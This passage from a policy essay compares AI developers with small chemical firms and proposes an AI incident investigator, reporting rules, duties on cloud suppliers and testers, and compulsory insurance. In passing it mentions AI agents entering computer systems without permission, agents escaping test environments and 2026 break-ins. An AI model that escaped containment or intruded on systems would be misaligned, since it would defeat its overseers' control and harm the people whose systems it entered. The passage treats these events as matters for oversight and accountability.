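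Nathan Calvin, who advised on SB 1047, argued that no approach to regulation can reach highly specialised small models. He is probably right about someone who secretly builds a model to cause harm, but probably not about the hypothetical biology laboratory, which has an address, customers and a reputation. Like T2, the laboratory is more likely to miss a hazard than to conceal one it knows about.

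### Incident reports and an independent investigator

After the explosion at T2, investigators could visit the site, interview survivors and repeat the reaction. No public body has the job of investigating AI accidents in a similar way. Lawmakers could create one modelled on the Chemical Safety Board, with the power to demand records but not to fine anyone. If its budget matched the board's, it would cost about $14 million a year.

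Reports would need to come from more than the leading developers. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt, which is broader than most of SB 53's definition. But only frontier developers would have to report. A better rule would require a report from any company whose AI agent entered a computer system without permission, whoever trained the model, and let victims file one too. A first report wouldn't need to be longer than a page.

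Many of these reports would concern trivial events. The Chemical Safety Board receives about 100 reports a year, and AI agents could easily produce far more. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, identifies how to sort incident reports as one of the choices that will shape California's approach for years, and says the state needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The new body could investigate perhaps ten cases a year and publish simple counts of the rest.

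Relying on outside evaluators for this work has limits, although companies may object that evaluators already do it, as METR did after the attack on Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on developers for access to future models and may feel pressure to soften their findings. Evaluators' contracts often limit what they can publish, and a small developer may never invite an evaluator.

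Small developers might benefit most from the published findings. A large competitor already knew how T2's mixture behaved, but T2 never found out. If a leading AI company discovers that its agents can escape a common type of test environment, a ten-person firm using the same software needs to know. An official body could publish the lesson without naming the company, which would make companies more willing to report near misses.

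A harder problem is that the evidence may not exist. The fire at T2 destroyed many of the company's records, and an AI firm may never have saved any. Anyone running agents with internet access should have to keep logs for, say, 90 days. This rule would not help when a criminal runs a model on private computers, but the investigator could still collect evidence from the victim.

### Duties on cloud companies and on firms that outsource testing

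Companies that rent out computing power know who their biggest customers are. They could tell a customer about the screening test when it rents enough chips to reach the threshold, and report the largest customers to the regulator. The table shows how many H100 chips each job would keep busy for 90 days, at the speed assumed earlier:

| Job | Operations | Chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Model at the American threshold | 10²⁶ | about 32,000 |
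| Model at the European threshold | 10²⁵ | about 3,200 |
| General-purpose model that would need a screening test | 10²⁴ | about 320 |
| Invented biology laboratory | 1.2 × 10²² | about 4 |
| Invented fine-tuning firm | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | less than 1 |

A supplier can easily notice a customer with 320 chips, but the biology laboratory would look like thousands of other customers. Supplier duties would therefore work for the start-up but not for the other two.

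Requiring computing suppliers to identify developers by the amount of computing they use would cost little, because suppliers already have the billing records and would not need to look at a customer's data or code. A developer that wanted to avoid attention could split the work among several suppliers or use one abroad. The requirement would still help with firms that didn't know about the rules, and the history of small chemical firms suggests there would be many of them.

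Outsourced testing needs a different rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, giving a model to another company mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so the developer would not have to publish a transparency report first. This exemption is sensible, because without it developers would have to report on a model before anyone outside had tested it. But it leaves nobody with a specific duty to make sure the test is safe.

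The developer and the tester should have to sign a short agreement before each test of a model that can act on its own, naming who controls the network, who can stop the test and who has checked that the model can't reach the internet. Both companies would remain responsible and would have to report an escape. The agreement might take a few days of staff time, which is worthwhile if it prevents even one break-in like those of 2026.

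Extra responsibility could deter testers, who are already scarce. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith testers who follow established good practice. Checking the network before the test could be one of the conditions for that protection.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

A small AI developer may not be able to pay for the harm it causes, so liability alone gives it too little reason to be careful. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance can reduce harm if insurers watch their customers closely enough to offset the carelessness that insurance encourages. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

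Trout proposes requiring only a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, rather than making every developer buy a cheap, general policy. The insurer would ideally be a mutual, which is owned by its customers. Each member of a mutual helps pay for the others' accidents, so it has a reason to want them to be careful. Developers could not meet the requirement by setting up their own insurance subsidiaries.

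A small developer could have to join once its model crossed a capability trigger. For $1 billion of cover, a fair premium would depend on the chance of a catastrophe:

| Chance of a $1 billion loss per year | Fair premium | Share of the invented start-up's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | 200% |

The start-up could easily afford the first premium, but the last would probably put it out of business. No AI catastrophe of this kind has happened, so nobody has enough data to say which premium is right.

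Published models are even harder to insure. A chemical plant's policy can end when the plant closes, but people may still be using a published model ten years after its developer goes bankrupt. The developer could pay one larger premium at release to cover those years. Publishing a model would then cost more than keeping it private, which is fair if publication increases the risk but would be a heavy burden on a volunteer project.

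Lawmakers can extend liability without requiring insurance. A draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office has separate sections on the liability of developers and of businesses that deploy AI. Making a wealthy customer share liability for a model it commissions from a start-up would at least mean that one liable party could pay damages.

Compulsory insurance for small developers should wait until capability tests have a track record. Insurers could then charge less for a model that passes, or for one with restricted access. Without such tests, they would have to charge careful and careless start-ups about the same, and Shavell's analysis suggests that compulsory insurance could then make developers less careful.
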